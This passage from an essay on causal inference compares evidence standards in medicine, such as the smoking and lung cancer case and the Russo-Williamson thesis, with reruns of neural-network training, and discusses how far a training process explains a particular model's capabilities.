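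### Gallistel's objection

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks neuroscientists have been looking for the wrong thing. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam King start from what animals have to remember. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs more or less straight home, so it must keep track of distance and direction. Skinner's rat, which presses a lever faster as the minute runs out, must have stored roughly how long a minute is. The brain has to store these quantities in a form it can later use in a calculation.

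Gallistel argues that the strength of a synapse is badly suited to storing the length of the interval between two events. That strength depends on how often the events occurred together, the time between them and how long ago they happened. Many different histories can leave a synapse equally strong, so the brain could not work out the interval from the strength. He adds that people who believe in synaptic storage rarely say how a synapse would represent a number. He suggests that a molecule inside the nerve cell, perhaps something like RNA, stores it instead.

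Some evidence supports his view. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead to them. The cells learned to pause their firing after a particular delay of between 150 and 300 milliseconds, even though the incoming signal carried no information about timing. This suggests that a cell can store a time interval internally. It doesn't show that the ferret's other memories work in the same way, and nobody has found a molecule that stores the interval.

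Most neuroscientists still think that memories are stored mainly in the connections between cells. They usually reply to Gallistel that a pattern across many synapses can hold a quantity even if no single synapse can. Artificial networks lend this some support. The language model GPT-J stores its ability to do addition in its weights, which work a little like synapses, so adjustable connections are enough for some arithmetic. This doesn't show whether a rat's brain works the same way.

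The dispute has not weakened the link between reinforcement and lever pressing, whereas the theory of blending inheritance nearly discredited natural selection. Darwin's explanation went further beyond what people had observed than Skinner's did. Skinner watched the same rat before and after the food arrived, so any theory of storage has to be consistent with the change he saw. Darwin claimed that small changes would add up over thousands of generations. Nobody had seen that happen, and whether it could happen depended on a property of inheritance that nobody yet knew.

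## What evidence establishes a cause when its mechanism is unknown?

Skinner controlled when the food arrived and watched the rat's behaviour change in response. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, based a definition of causation on this kind of test in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if changing X in the right way would change Y, or make Y more or less likely.

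The way we change X matters because two things can change together without one causing the other. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Woodward therefore sets conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. It has to take over control of X from whatever normally sets it, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to Y's other causes. A fall in air pressure doesn't qualify as an intervention on the needle, because it brings the storm by a route that doesn't pass through the needle.

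The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. X causes Y if, for at least two values x₁ and x₂,

P(Y | do(X = x₁)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₂))

where do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x. A storm is likely when the needle happens to be low, but setting the needle low makes a storm no more likely than setting it high.

A cause can affect the same outcome in two ways that cancel out. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely. If the two effects balanced exactly, giving more women the pill would leave the total number of clots unchanged. Woodward deals with this by allowing other variables to be held fixed. Among women who would not be pregnant with or without the pill, it still changes the risk of clots, so it counts as a cause.

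None of this requires knowing the parts and steps between X and Y. Someone who flips a switch many times and sees a lamp go on and off has excellent evidence that the switch controls the lamp, even if they know nothing about wiring. They do need to know that flipping the switch doesn't affect the lamp some other way, such as by signalling a friend to turn it on. The definition covers only what a causal claim means, and philosophers of medicine disagree about how much evidence we need before accepting one.

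### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim in medicine needs two kinds of evidence. Difference-making evidence is evidence that changing the supposed cause changes the effect when other causes are held fixed. Mechanistic evidence concerns the parts and steps that link the two. Williamson states the thesis more exactly in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019). To establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish that A and B are correlated after allowing for other factors that might explain the correlation, and that some mechanism linking A to B can account for the correlation.

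Researchers have established a claim when they can use it as evidence for further claims and don't expect later findings to overturn it. A health department can reasonably act on weaker evidence as a precaution.

The main reason for the thesis is that a correlation between A and B can have many explanations besides A causing B. B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Doctors may have treated the two groups being compared differently, or A and B may both have risen over the years for unrelated reasons. In Williamson's example, one large study found more of certain cancers among people who spent the most time on mobile phone calls, and another large study, from Sweden, had similar results. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judged the evidence of a mechanism to be weak and did not consider the causal claim established.

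Russo and Williamson also base an argument on how doctors use causal claims, which is to explain illness as well as to prevent it. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, reports Russo and Williamson's view that a causal claim can explain an outcome only if a mechanism actually links the cause to the outcome.

Williamson denies that the thesis forbids researchers from crediting a cause before they discover how it works. He asks only that they establish that a suitable mechanism exists, which they may be able to do without learning its details. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, had already complained that the original wording was ambiguous about how much evidence of a mechanism it required. She also distinguished the type of evidence from what it is evidence of. A clinical trial could in principle be evidence that a mechanism exists, even though nobody in the trial looked at one. Illari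 concluded that the thesis is true on two weaker readings and false on stronger ones.

### Howick and Broadbent

*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) argues that good comparative studies are often enough to establish a cause. Doctors used aspirin for pain for a century before anyone identified how it works. Researchers still have a poor understanding of how general anaesthesia works and how deep brain stimulation suppresses tremors in patients with advanced Parkinson's disease.

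He also thinks that mechanisms have a bad record as evidence. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are dangerous, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppress them. In a randomised trial that ended early, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also had another effect that the doctors' reasoning had left out.

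Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for Russo and Williamson, because both kinds of evidence agreed. One study compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, followed them for ten years or more, and found lower mortality from almost every cause among those who took it. The mechanism was plausible too, since oestrogen seemed to lower blood lipids and widen blood vessels. A randomised trial then suggested that the treatment made women more likely to die of heart disease and stroke, though some researchers think it may still protect women in their fifties. The earlier data had also shown that women who didn't take hormones were more likely to be murdered. Oestrogen is very unlikely to prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

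Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, accepts that a causal claim may imply that some mechanism exists, but argues that researchers can be entitled to make the claim without identifying the mechanism. He calls finding mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method", as quoted by Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*

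Williamson replies to cases like aspirin that if several large, well-run, independent studies find a strong effect, nothing else can explain it, and no settled science rules out a mechanism, then the studies establish by elimination that some mechanism exists. He adds that evidence rarely meets these conditions in practice. Howick considers this argument circular because it infers the mechanism from the effect and then counts the mechanism as support for the effect.

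I think Howick is right that the inference adds no new evidence. Williamson's reply defends the thesis but makes it much less demanding, because when the studies are strong, a researcher who follows the thesis does exactly what Howick recommends. The two still disagree about cases where the studies are weaker. Williamson would let laboratory work make up for the weakness, while orthodox evidence-based medicine ranks such work near the bottom of its hierarchy of evidence.

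### Smoking and lung cancer

The link between smoking and lung cancer is the best test of whether evidence can establish a cause without a known mechanism. Researchers accepted that smoking causes lung cancer decades before they could trace the process in molecular detail, and they could not settle the question by randomly assigning people to smoke.

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) begins with the rise in deaths recorded as lung cancer in England and Wales, from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. In an interview in the archive of Cancer World (2017), Richard Doll recalled that pathologists had painted tobacco tar on the skin of mice after smoking was first suspected in the 1920s. The mice did not get tumours, so researchers dismissed smoking and looked for other causes. Laboratory work on the mechanism had therefore misled them for about twenty years.

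Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used a case-control design, in which researchers start with people who are already ill and look back at their past habits. They asked patients in London hospitals about their smoking and compared those who had lung cancer with similar patients who had other diseases. In such a study, sick people may misremember, and interviewers who know the diagnosis may press harder. So Doll and Hill also wrote to British doctors in 1951, recorded the smoking habits of about 40,000 of them, and tracked their deaths and the causes. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn did the same with men aged 50 to 69.

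| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doll and Hill, 1950 | 649 men with lung cancer, 649 men with other diseases | 2 non-smokers among the men with lung cancer, 27 among the others |
| Hammond and Horn, 1958 | Men followed for 44 months | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year: 12.8 among men who had never smoked, 127.2 among men who smoked only cigarettes |
| Doll and Hill, 1964 | Male doctors followed for ten years | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men a year: 0.07 among non-smokers, 0.57 at 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15–24, 2.27 at 25 or more |

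R. A. Fisher did not accept that smoking had been shown to cause lung cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) pointed out that the two could also be correlated if the early stages of cancer made people want to smoke, or if something else caused both. He favoured a common cause, probably genetic. Some people might inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer. Identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins did, which suggested that genes had some influence on smoking.

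Fisher was pointing out exactly the weakness that worries Russo and Williamson. But his opponents did not answer him by finding the mechanism.

### Cornfield's argument against a hidden cause

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959, reprinted 2009), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, worked out how strong a hidden common cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene is responsible for the whole difference. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer without the gene and *b* the higher risk with it. Let f₁ be the proportion of smokers who carry the gene, and f₀ the proportion of non-smokers. Then

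smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = [a + f₁(b − a)] ÷ [a + f₀(b − a)]

If *a* is zero, this equals f₁ ÷ f₀. If *a* is greater than zero, it adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which brings the ratio closer to 1. So the ratio of risks cannot exceed f₁ ÷ f₀. In Hammond and Horn's data, men who smoked only cigarettes had about ten times the risk of men who had never smoked. The gene would therefore have to be at least ten times as common among the smokers. It would also have to raise a carrier's risk at least tenfold.

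The figures for heavy smokers are even harder to explain this way. Doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 32 times the rate of non-smokers. If even 5% of non-smokers carried the gene, 160% of these heavy smokers would have to carry it. So the gene would have to be rare among non-smokers, nearly universal among heavy smokers, and somewhere in between among moderate smokers. Nobody had found a gene like this, and the twin studies showed only that genes had some effect on smoking.

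The argument shows how much more common a hidden cause must be among smokers, but it doesn't rule out every such cause. It left Fisher's side to find a candidate. The argument is also weaker when the effect is small. If smokers had only 10% more lung cancer, a gene that was 1.1 times as common among them could explain the difference, and many things differ that much between smokers and non-smokers.

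Other facts counted against a genetic explanation. Lung cancer deaths had risen about fifteenfold in 25 years, which is faster than genes spread through a population, though better diagnosis might account for part of the rise. Doctors who gave up smoking also had lower death rates than those who carried on.

### Hill on plausibility

The Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General's advisory committee reached the same conclusion in 1964. *Association and causation in epidemiology* (Wakeford, 2015) notes that these conclusions followed a long battle with opponents of the causal interpretation. Hill drew on that experience in a 1965 lecture, where he offered nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality (the cause comes first), biological gradient (more exposure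 brings more disease), plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy.

Hill thought it helpful if a suspected cause was biologically plausible, but called this "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. The mouse experiments of the 1920s illustrate his point. He was a little stricter about coherence, saying that a causal interpretation should not seriously conflict with what is generally known about the disease. Wilde reports that Russo and Williamson count Hill as an ally, taking strength as a sign of correlation and coherence as a sign of mechanism. Their reading goes somewhat further than Hill, who said that none of his nine considerations was indispensable.

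A detailed molecular link came in 1996, 46 years after Doll and Hill's first study and 34 years after the Royal College's report. Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues studied benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke that the body turns into a compound that sticks to DNA. They exposed human cells to this compound and mapped where it attached to p53, a gene that normally helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. It attached most strongly at three places where lung tumours often have mutations.

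### Gillies's weaker thesis

The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that Doll and his colleague Richard Peto were justified in 1976 in treating smoking as an established cause of lung cancer, although the mechanism was then only plausible. By "plausible" Gillies means that general background knowledge supports the mechanism, even if nobody has tested it directly. Scientists knew that smoke contains many chemicals, that some of them reach the lungs, and that some chemicals cause cancer. As the Cancer Research Institute's *Smoke Screens* recounts, Katsusaburo Yamagiwa had produced cancers in rabbits by painting their ears with coal tar, and researchers in England later isolated the compounds responsible. In 1953 a new experiment with tobacco tar gave mice skin cancer.

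Gillies therefore weakens the thesis. Researchers must establish the correlation, but the mechanism need only be plausible.

This helps explain why the 1920s experiments misled people, and why the 1953 ones could not have settled the matter. Tar might cause cancer on a mouse's back while the human lung clears it away. *Mechanistic reasoning and the problem of masking* (Wilde, 2021) discusses the general difficulty, which Illari named masking. A may have one mechanism that produces B and another that cancels the effect, so that A makes no difference overall. The contraceptive pill in the example above would do this if its two effects on clotting balanced. Masking is a reason not to rely on a mechanism alone, but it doesn't count against Gillies, because he requires an established correlation, and the studies of smokers measured the combined result of everything smoking does to the body.

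EBM+, a stricter approach that Wilde describes, rates the correlation and the existence of a mechanism separately, on a scale from "established" to "ruled out", and gives the causal claim the lower of the two ratings. By that rule, smoking in 1962 was an established cause only if the evidence then available had also established that a mechanism existed. A defender of EBM+ can say that it had, because the studies were so strong that nothing else could explain their results, but then the separate rating for mechanism adds nothing.

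Gillies's version has its own difficulty. If "smoking causes cancer" implies that a mechanism exists, it seems odd to call the causal claim established but the existence of a mechanism merely plausible. We can resolve this by separating what researchers need before accepting a cause from what they can infer afterwards. Doctors in 1962 could start with a plausible mechanism and strong studies, conclude that smoking causes lung cancer, and then infer that some mechanism must exist, though it was still unknown. I find this the most sensible reading of the case, and it fits the way Doll spoke. Recalling a public debate with Fisher in Cambridge, Doll distinguished calling something "a cause" of a disease from calling it "the cause", which he thought was appropriate when discussing the mechanism that produces the disease. He and Hill had claimed only that smoking was "a cause" of lung cancer.

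### Rerunning a training process

*Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022) defends applying the thesis beyond medicine, in subjects such as economics and sociology. Causes should be easier to establish in neural networks than in either medicine or the social sciences, because engineers can train the same network twice from the same starting weights, with one factor changed, and compare the results. Doll and Hill could not run a comparable experiment.

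Rerunning training with a deliberate change is close to an ideal intervention in Woodward's sense. For example, the suspected cause X might be whether the pretraining text contains written sums, and the effect Y might be whether the finished model can add. The engineer decides X, so nothing about the model could have influenced it. A rerun rules out reverse causation and removes most confounding, but it leaves open the other four of the six rival explanations below, which all come from Williamson's list.

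| Rival explanation | In medicine | In a rerun of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse causation | Early disease changes people's habits | Impossible, because the engineer makes the change before training |
| Confounding | Smokers differ from non-smokers in other ways | Mostly removed, if the engineer holds everything else fixed |
| Chance | Too few patients | Remains, because runs with different seeds get different scores |
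| Unequal treatment | Doctors give one group better care | Remains, because engineers may tune one run more carefully |
| Unequal measurement | Doctors look harder for disease in one group | Remains, for instance if a scoring program rejects one model's answer format |
| Fishing | Researchers measure many outcomes and report the striking one | Remains, because engineers can try many benchmarks |

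Engineers can address the remaining problems without looking inside the network by repeating both runs with several seeds, tuning them equally and choosing the test in advance. If scores usually vary by three points from seed to seed, a two-point gain in a single pair of runs is weak evidence of improvement, and even full knowledge of the network's circuits would not make that gain reliable.

Changing only one factor is also hard. Suppose an engineer removes every sum from the pretraining text. The text is shorter, so the model gets fewer updates. The engineer could fill the gap with recipes, but then the model also trains on more recipes. Both comparisons with the original run are legitimate. The first measures the effect of dropping the sums, and the second measures the effect of replacing them with recipes.

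In medicine, requiring that a mechanism exist can exclude absurd claims. Howick and Williamson both discuss a trial in which someone prayed in 2000 for a random half of a group of hospital patients who had been ill between 1990 and 1996. The patients in that half had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson rejects the result because known science doesn't allow for a mechanism that runs backwards in time. Howick would reject it on statistical grounds, because the study found no significant difference in deaths, and the differences it did find were tiny and may have come from measuring many outcomes.

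In a neural network, the update rule guarantees a path from data to weights. But it does so for every page in the training text, whether the page is about sums or sheep. The requirement that some path should exist is therefore easy to meet and rules out almost nothing. It can't distinguish the pages that taught the model to add from those that made no difference to its sums. A comparison between runs can, at least for large groups of pages. (Estimating the effect of particular examples takes special methods.)

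*Mechanisms, good and bad* (Kincaid, 2021) distinguishes horizontal mechanisms, which lie between a cause and its effect, from vertical ones, which are the lower-level parts that make up a property. The sequence of updates that turns a network's starting weights into its final ones is horizontal. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J is vertical, because it is part of what the model's ability to add consists of. Fisher's doubts about smoking concerned a horizontal mechanism, the route from smoke to tumour. For a trained network, that route is on record, even if it is hard to summarise. The unknown mechanism is usually the vertical one, and I don't see why an engineer would need to know it to show that removing the sums removed the ability.

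One good reason to still want mechanistic evidence is to find out which part of a change mattered. Williamson gives the example of certain Chinese herbs. By 2002 there was good evidence that they cause cancer, but not that one ingredient, aristolochic acid, was responsible. When IARC returned to the question some years later, it had few new studies of patients but much stronger evidence about how the acid acts in the body, and it concluded that the acid causes cancer. A change to training can also have several parts. An engineer who adds a stage of reinforcement learning also makes the model see certain questions again and practise a certain answer format. A comparison can show that the stage as a whole raised the score. To find out which part raised it, the engineer can run further comparisons or look inside the network. For a small model, further comparisons are often easier.

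These experiments may be too expensive for a large model. A company that spends months on one pretraining run is unlikely to repeat it without the sums in the training data. Researchers then have to compare existing models from different companies, which vary in size, data and architecture. Much like Doll and Hill, they have to worry about hidden common causes. Cornfield's reasoning can help if the models differ enormously in performance. If the difference is modest, evidence about what happens inside the models may be the best way to choose between explanations. Researchers can also run the experiment on a small model, but then they need grounds for applying the result to the large one, and supporters of the thesis think this also requires knowing the mechanism.

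The other reason is that mechanistic evidence can show more exactly what the effect was. If removing the sums lowered the score from 90% to 10%, the sums made the difference, whether the model can no longer add or can still add but no longer recognises the plus sign. Testing it on sums written out in words would help distinguish these possibilities, and so would examining its internal states.

### Dividing the credit

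When several parts of training matter, there is sometimes no factual answer to how much each contributed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1974 with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built.

The percentages of deaths attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In a well-known example from 1979, Hammond and colleagues published lung cancer death rates for American asbestos workers and for other men. Per 100,000 men a year, the rate was about 11 for men exposed to neither smoke nor asbestos, 58 for asbestos alone, 123 for smoking alone and 602 for both. Among the men exposed to both, about 90% of the deaths would not have occurred if they had never smoked (602 would fall to 58), and about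 80% would not have occurred if they had never worked with asbestos (602 would fall to 123). The two percentages add up to 170% because many of these deaths needed both causes, so removing either would have prevented them.

The same thing can happen in training. Suppose engineers train a model in four different ways and test each version on arithmetic problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
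| Pretraining only | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0% |
| Both | 70% |

How much of the 70% accuracy we attribute to reinforcement learning depends on the order in which we add the training stages. If we start with pretraining and then add reinforcement learning, accuracy rises from 20% to 70%, so reinforcement learning adds 50 points. If we start with reinforcement learning, it adds nothing, because a model with random weights almost never produces a correct answer for the reward to strengthen. Pretraining then adds all 70 points.

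Economists have a standard way to divide a joint product, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The Shapley value of each contributor is the average of what it adds, taken over every possible order. For this example,

pretraining: (20 + 70) ÷ 2 = 45 points

reinforcement learning: (50 + 0) ÷ 2 = 25 points

The shares add up to 70. Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a contributor that never adds anything must get nothing, contributors that play interchangeable roles must get equal shares, and when two games are added together, each contributor's shares must add together as well. These conditions are reasonable for splitting a bill or a profit, but they concern fairness and consistency, and no experiment on the network could show that they are the right ones.

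Pretraining alone adds 20 points, reinforcement learning alone adds none, and the remaining 50 appear only when the model has had both. The rule splits this interaction evenly, giving 25 points to each. We could instead give all 50 to reinforcement learning on the grounds that engineers always do it second, or all 50 to pretraining on the grounds that nothing works without it. All three choices are consistent with the table.

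The division also depends on how we count the contributors. Suppose the engineers describe pretraining as two parts, an early half and a late half, and that accuracy is zero whenever the model has had only one of them. The two halves together still give 20%, and adding reinforcement learning still gives 70%. The three contributors can be added in six orders. Reinforcement learning adds 50 points in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value falls from 25 points to 100 ÷ 6, or about 17. The value changed only because the engineers described the same training differently.

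If engineers had measured the four accuracy figures, they would have discovered that pretraining alone gives 20% accuracy, that reinforcement learning achieves nothing without pretraining, and that adding reinforcement learning to this pretrained model raises accuracy by 50 percentage points. An engineer deciding whether to pay for reinforcement learning needs the last of these facts, and doesn't need to know what share of the accuracy each stage contributed.

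## Does a training process explain why one particular model has a capability?

Suppose an engineer trains 100 models, changing only the seed, and 90 of them learn to add. This is good evidence about the recipe, meaning everything in the training process except the seed. It is less clear what we can conclude from it about model 37, one of the 90. Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument since the 1980s about whether natural selection can explain why one particular animal has a trait, or only why the trait is common in its population.

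### Sober's classroom

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level, an example retold in Cheng (2025), *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam could read before he was admitted, and a stricter rule would have kept him out without changing how well he reads.

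Sober thought that natural selection works like the admission rule. Selection against pale moths explains why most moths in a wood are dark, but any one of them is dark because it inherited a gene for dark wings and developed normally. If selection had favoured pale moths, its parents might have died before breeding and it would never have existed, but no change in selection would have made that same moth pale.

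Karen Neander replied in 1988 that the classroom has only one round of sorting, whereas selection in nature is cumulative. Suppose a complex trait needs two mutations, each of which happens once in a million births. The chance that a newborn gets both is one in a trillion. But if the first mutation is useful and selection spreads it to the whole population, a newborn needs only the second, and the chance of getting it is one in a million. Selection has changed which traits are likely to arise, and the admission rule cannot do this. Neander concluded that selection helps explain why an individual has a complex trait, because it helps explain how the trait came to exist.

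Sober could not see how this refuted him. Cheng credits Denis Walsh with clearing up much of the confusion in 1998. The sentence "selection explains why an animal in this population has eyes" could mean that selection explains why the population contains any animals with eyes, or that it explains why some particular animal has them. Neander's argument supports the claim about the population, and Sober had denied only the claim about the particular animal.

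The term "natural selection" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, some authors use it for the whole repeated cycle, including variation and inheritance, while others use it more narrowly, leaving these out. If selection includes inheritance, it helps explain an individual's traits, since Sober himself explains them by inheritance and development.

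Sober assumed that selection explains why a moth is dark rather than pale only if the same moth would have been pale under the opposite selection. Later critics attacked this test. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, objects that tests of this kind fail when two causes each guarantee the result. Suppose leaves on the railway line and a drivers' strike both stop a traveller from getting from London to Paris. Removing either obstacle alone would not have got him there, so the test wrongly implies that neither explains why he didn't arrive.

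Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, replies on Sober's behalf that the moth's case is different. Anyone who asks why a moth is dark rather than pale assumes that the moth exists. Selection can affect whether it exists, but if it does exist, only inheritance, mutation and development affect its colour.

McLoone (2022), in *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*, describes the debate as ongoing. Cheng argues that the two sides have mostly been answering two different, reasonable questions. One is why there is a dark moth here at all, and the other is why this moth, given that it exists, is dark and not pale. Cheng also thinks that Sober's claim has exceptions even as an answer to his own question. A bacterium can pick up a gene from a bacterium of another species and live on. If selection had eliminated the gene in that species, the same bacterium would have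 lacked it.

This exception matters for neural networks, because a network also persists while training changes it.

### Altering one model and choosing among many

A training process can explain why one particular model has a capability. Gradient descent changes a single model, so it is more like teaching Sam to read than like admitting him to a classroom. Suppose an engineer trains the same starting weights on text without sums. If the resulting model cannot add, the case meets Sober's test, because the same individual would have lacked the ability under different training.

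One could object that a network with different final weights is a different model. Philosophers have made a similar objection about the bacterium, which Cheng finds strained because one extra gene is a small part of what a bacterium is. Training changes far more of a network than that. But the engineer can avoid the problem by asking why the starting weights, which are the same in both runs, turned into a model that can add rather than one that can't.

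Gradient descent also avoids a difficulty that Birch raises for Sober's view. An account of how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue does not explain why the tongue is so well suited to catching insects. If selection cannot explain this for an individual chameleon either, it seems that nothing can. Unlike mutation, gradient descent uses the model's errors to compute each change, so the process that builds the ability also fits it to the task.

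Reinforcement learning involves some selection, but it selects among one model's answers and alters that model. Witteveen discusses a comparable case in biology, where an animal develops a trait only if enough of the animals around it have the trait, and selection keeps the trait common enough for this to happen. He classes the explanation as developmental, with selection as one component, and accepts that it explains why the individual has the trait.

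Choosing among finished models earns a different kind of credit. Suppose a recipe produces a model that can add in 15% of runs. A company trains 20 models with different seeds, tests them all and releases the best. The chance that at least one of them can add is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96

The company will therefore almost certainly release a model that can add, even though the recipe usually fails. Its choice of run 7 explains why customers get such a model, but not why run 7 can add. Run 7 learned to add in training, before the company tested it, and would still be able to add if the company had released run 8 instead. Another company that follows the same recipe once has an 85% chance of failure, which it could not tell from a report about the released model alone.

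If a model's accuracy rises to 80% halfway through a training run and then falls to 60%, an engineer may keep the halfway checkpoint. That choice explains why users get a model with 80% accuracy, but not how the model reached that accuracy.

Neander's point about cumulative selection becomes important when a method alternates between training models and choosing among them. In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, engineers train many models in parallel, regularly copy the weights of the better ones over those of the worse ones, and continue training. Suppose run 12 receives run 7's weights and then learns to add. The choice of run 7 affected what the later updates could achieve, so an explanation of run 12's ability should include that choice. It hardly matters whether run 12 is still "the same model" after the copy, because the history of the weights is clear.

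### Fisher's sex ratio

An engineer who knows that training gave a model an ability can explain why the model has it by tracing the actual sequence of updates, or may be able to show that almost any sequence would have led to the same ability. In 1983 Sober called the second kind an equilibrium explanation. His example was R. A. Fisher's account of why most animal species have about as many males as females.

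Fisher's argument depends on counting grandchildren. Every animal has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many young as the females. If 100 males and 300 females have 600 young, the average male has 6 and the average female has 2. A parent of four sons can then expect 24 grandchildren, and a parent of four daughters 8. Any inherited tendency to have sons will spread, and males will become less rare. If males become more common than females, a tendency to have daughters spreads instead. Neither tendency has an advantage when the numbers are equal, provided that sons and daughters take the same effort to raise.

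One species may have started with 10% males and another with 80%, and either may have gone through plagues and migrations. A biologist who knew all of this could describe how the sex ratio changed from year to year. Fisher's explanation works without that history and shows that the outcome did not depend on the starting ratio or those later events, which the year-by-year account could not show. But it does not identify the events that brought a species to its present ratio.

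The explanation also requires that parents differ in their inherited tendency to have sons and that animals mate throughout the population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers mate with their own sisters where they hatch, so a mother gains little by having many sons. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that such species should produce far more females than males, as they do.

The two-weight network described earlier, which computes w₁a + w₂b, can illustrate both kinds of explanation if it is trained several times, each time from a different pair of starting weights. In each run, the weights stop changing once the network gets its training sums right.

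| Starting weights | Final weights, many different sums | Final weights, 2 + 3 only | Answer to 10 + 1 after training on 2 + 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.88 and 1.08 | 9.9 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.77 and 1.15 | 8.8 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2.15 and 0.23 | 21.8 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 11 |

When the networks train on many different sums, the data and the update rule explain why they can add, and the starting weights don't matter. When they train only on 2 + 3, all four answer 5, but only the last one can add. It started with the right weights, and training did not change them. An engineer who saw only this network might wrongly credit its ability to training on 2 + 3.

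### The test across seeds

Nobody can prove that a large network will develop the same ability from every starting point, but researchers can train it with several random seeds and count how often the ability appears. If it appears nearly every time, there is probably an equilibrium explanation, though researchers may not yet know it. If it appears only sometimes, the training recipe is at best part of the explanation.

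Five successes with five seeds are fairly weak evidence that a recipe nearly always works, because a recipe that works only 55% of the time will still succeed on all five in about one attempt out of 20. With 100 seeds, a recipe would have to work 97% of the time to have the same chance of succeeding on all of them.

In 2020 Thomas McCoy and colleagues ran this test on text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, but the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer differed. On new pairs from the same collection, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

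The researchers then tested whether the models noticed when a sentence swapped subject and object. For example, "the nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the nurse". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so even the best run could not do this reliably. The results support the claim that the recipe produces about 84% accuracy on ordinary pairs in practically every run, but not that it produces the ability to tell who did what to whom.

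Jeevesh Juneja, Naomi Saphra and colleagues later found that classifiers like these fall into distinct clusters. They took pairs of fine-tuned models and mixed their weights in different proportions. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the halfway mixture. Every mixture of two models from the same cluster worked about as well as the originals, but the loss rose sharply partway between models from different clusters. On unfamiliar kinds of text, models in one cluster relied mainly on which words appeared, while models in another used simple rules about sentence structure.

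In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra discusses the possibility that models in the worse cluster were just slower and would have joined the better one with more training. To test this, the researchers looked at several checkpoints from each run. Some models did move to the better cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster became even more closely connected to it as training went on, so some runs were trapped. The training recipe cannot fully explain why a model ended up in the better cluster, because the same recipe left other models in the worse one.

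Much smaller models show the same kind of split. Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task that more than one rule could solve. Biderman and colleagues cite this study as confirming a link between what happens inside models and how they behave on new kinds of input.

Models can give the same answers throughout training and still have learned different rules. Suppose the training examples are balanced strings of brackets, such as "(())", and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "(()". A model can sort them correctly by matching each opening bracket with a later closing one, or just by counting each kind. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each kind but are not balanced. The explanation that these examples taught the model to match brackets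 would therefore be true of some models and false of others with identical training scores.

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow by looking at its attention patterns, which show how much the model draws on one part of the input when it processes another. When they disabled parts of the models, they found that these patterns sometimes did not carry out the rule, even though they helped predict it.

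Average scores can hide splits between training runs. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Rosie Zhao and others on models close to the size at which an ability first appears, where runs with different seeds form separate clusters. If half the runs score 95% and the other half score 5%, the average is 50%, a score no model has. The share of runs that succeed is much more informative.

Researchers can change that share by changing the training data. Tian Qin and colleagues trained language models on English sentences of varying complexity and diversity, and the mixture affected whether the models learned grammatical rules based on sentence structure or shortcuts based on surface patterns. Results varied most between seeds at intermediate mixtures. Similarly, training the two-weight network on enough different sums leaves it with only one solution. Data can therefore explain why the seed matters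 in one training process and not in another.

### The same ability in different parts

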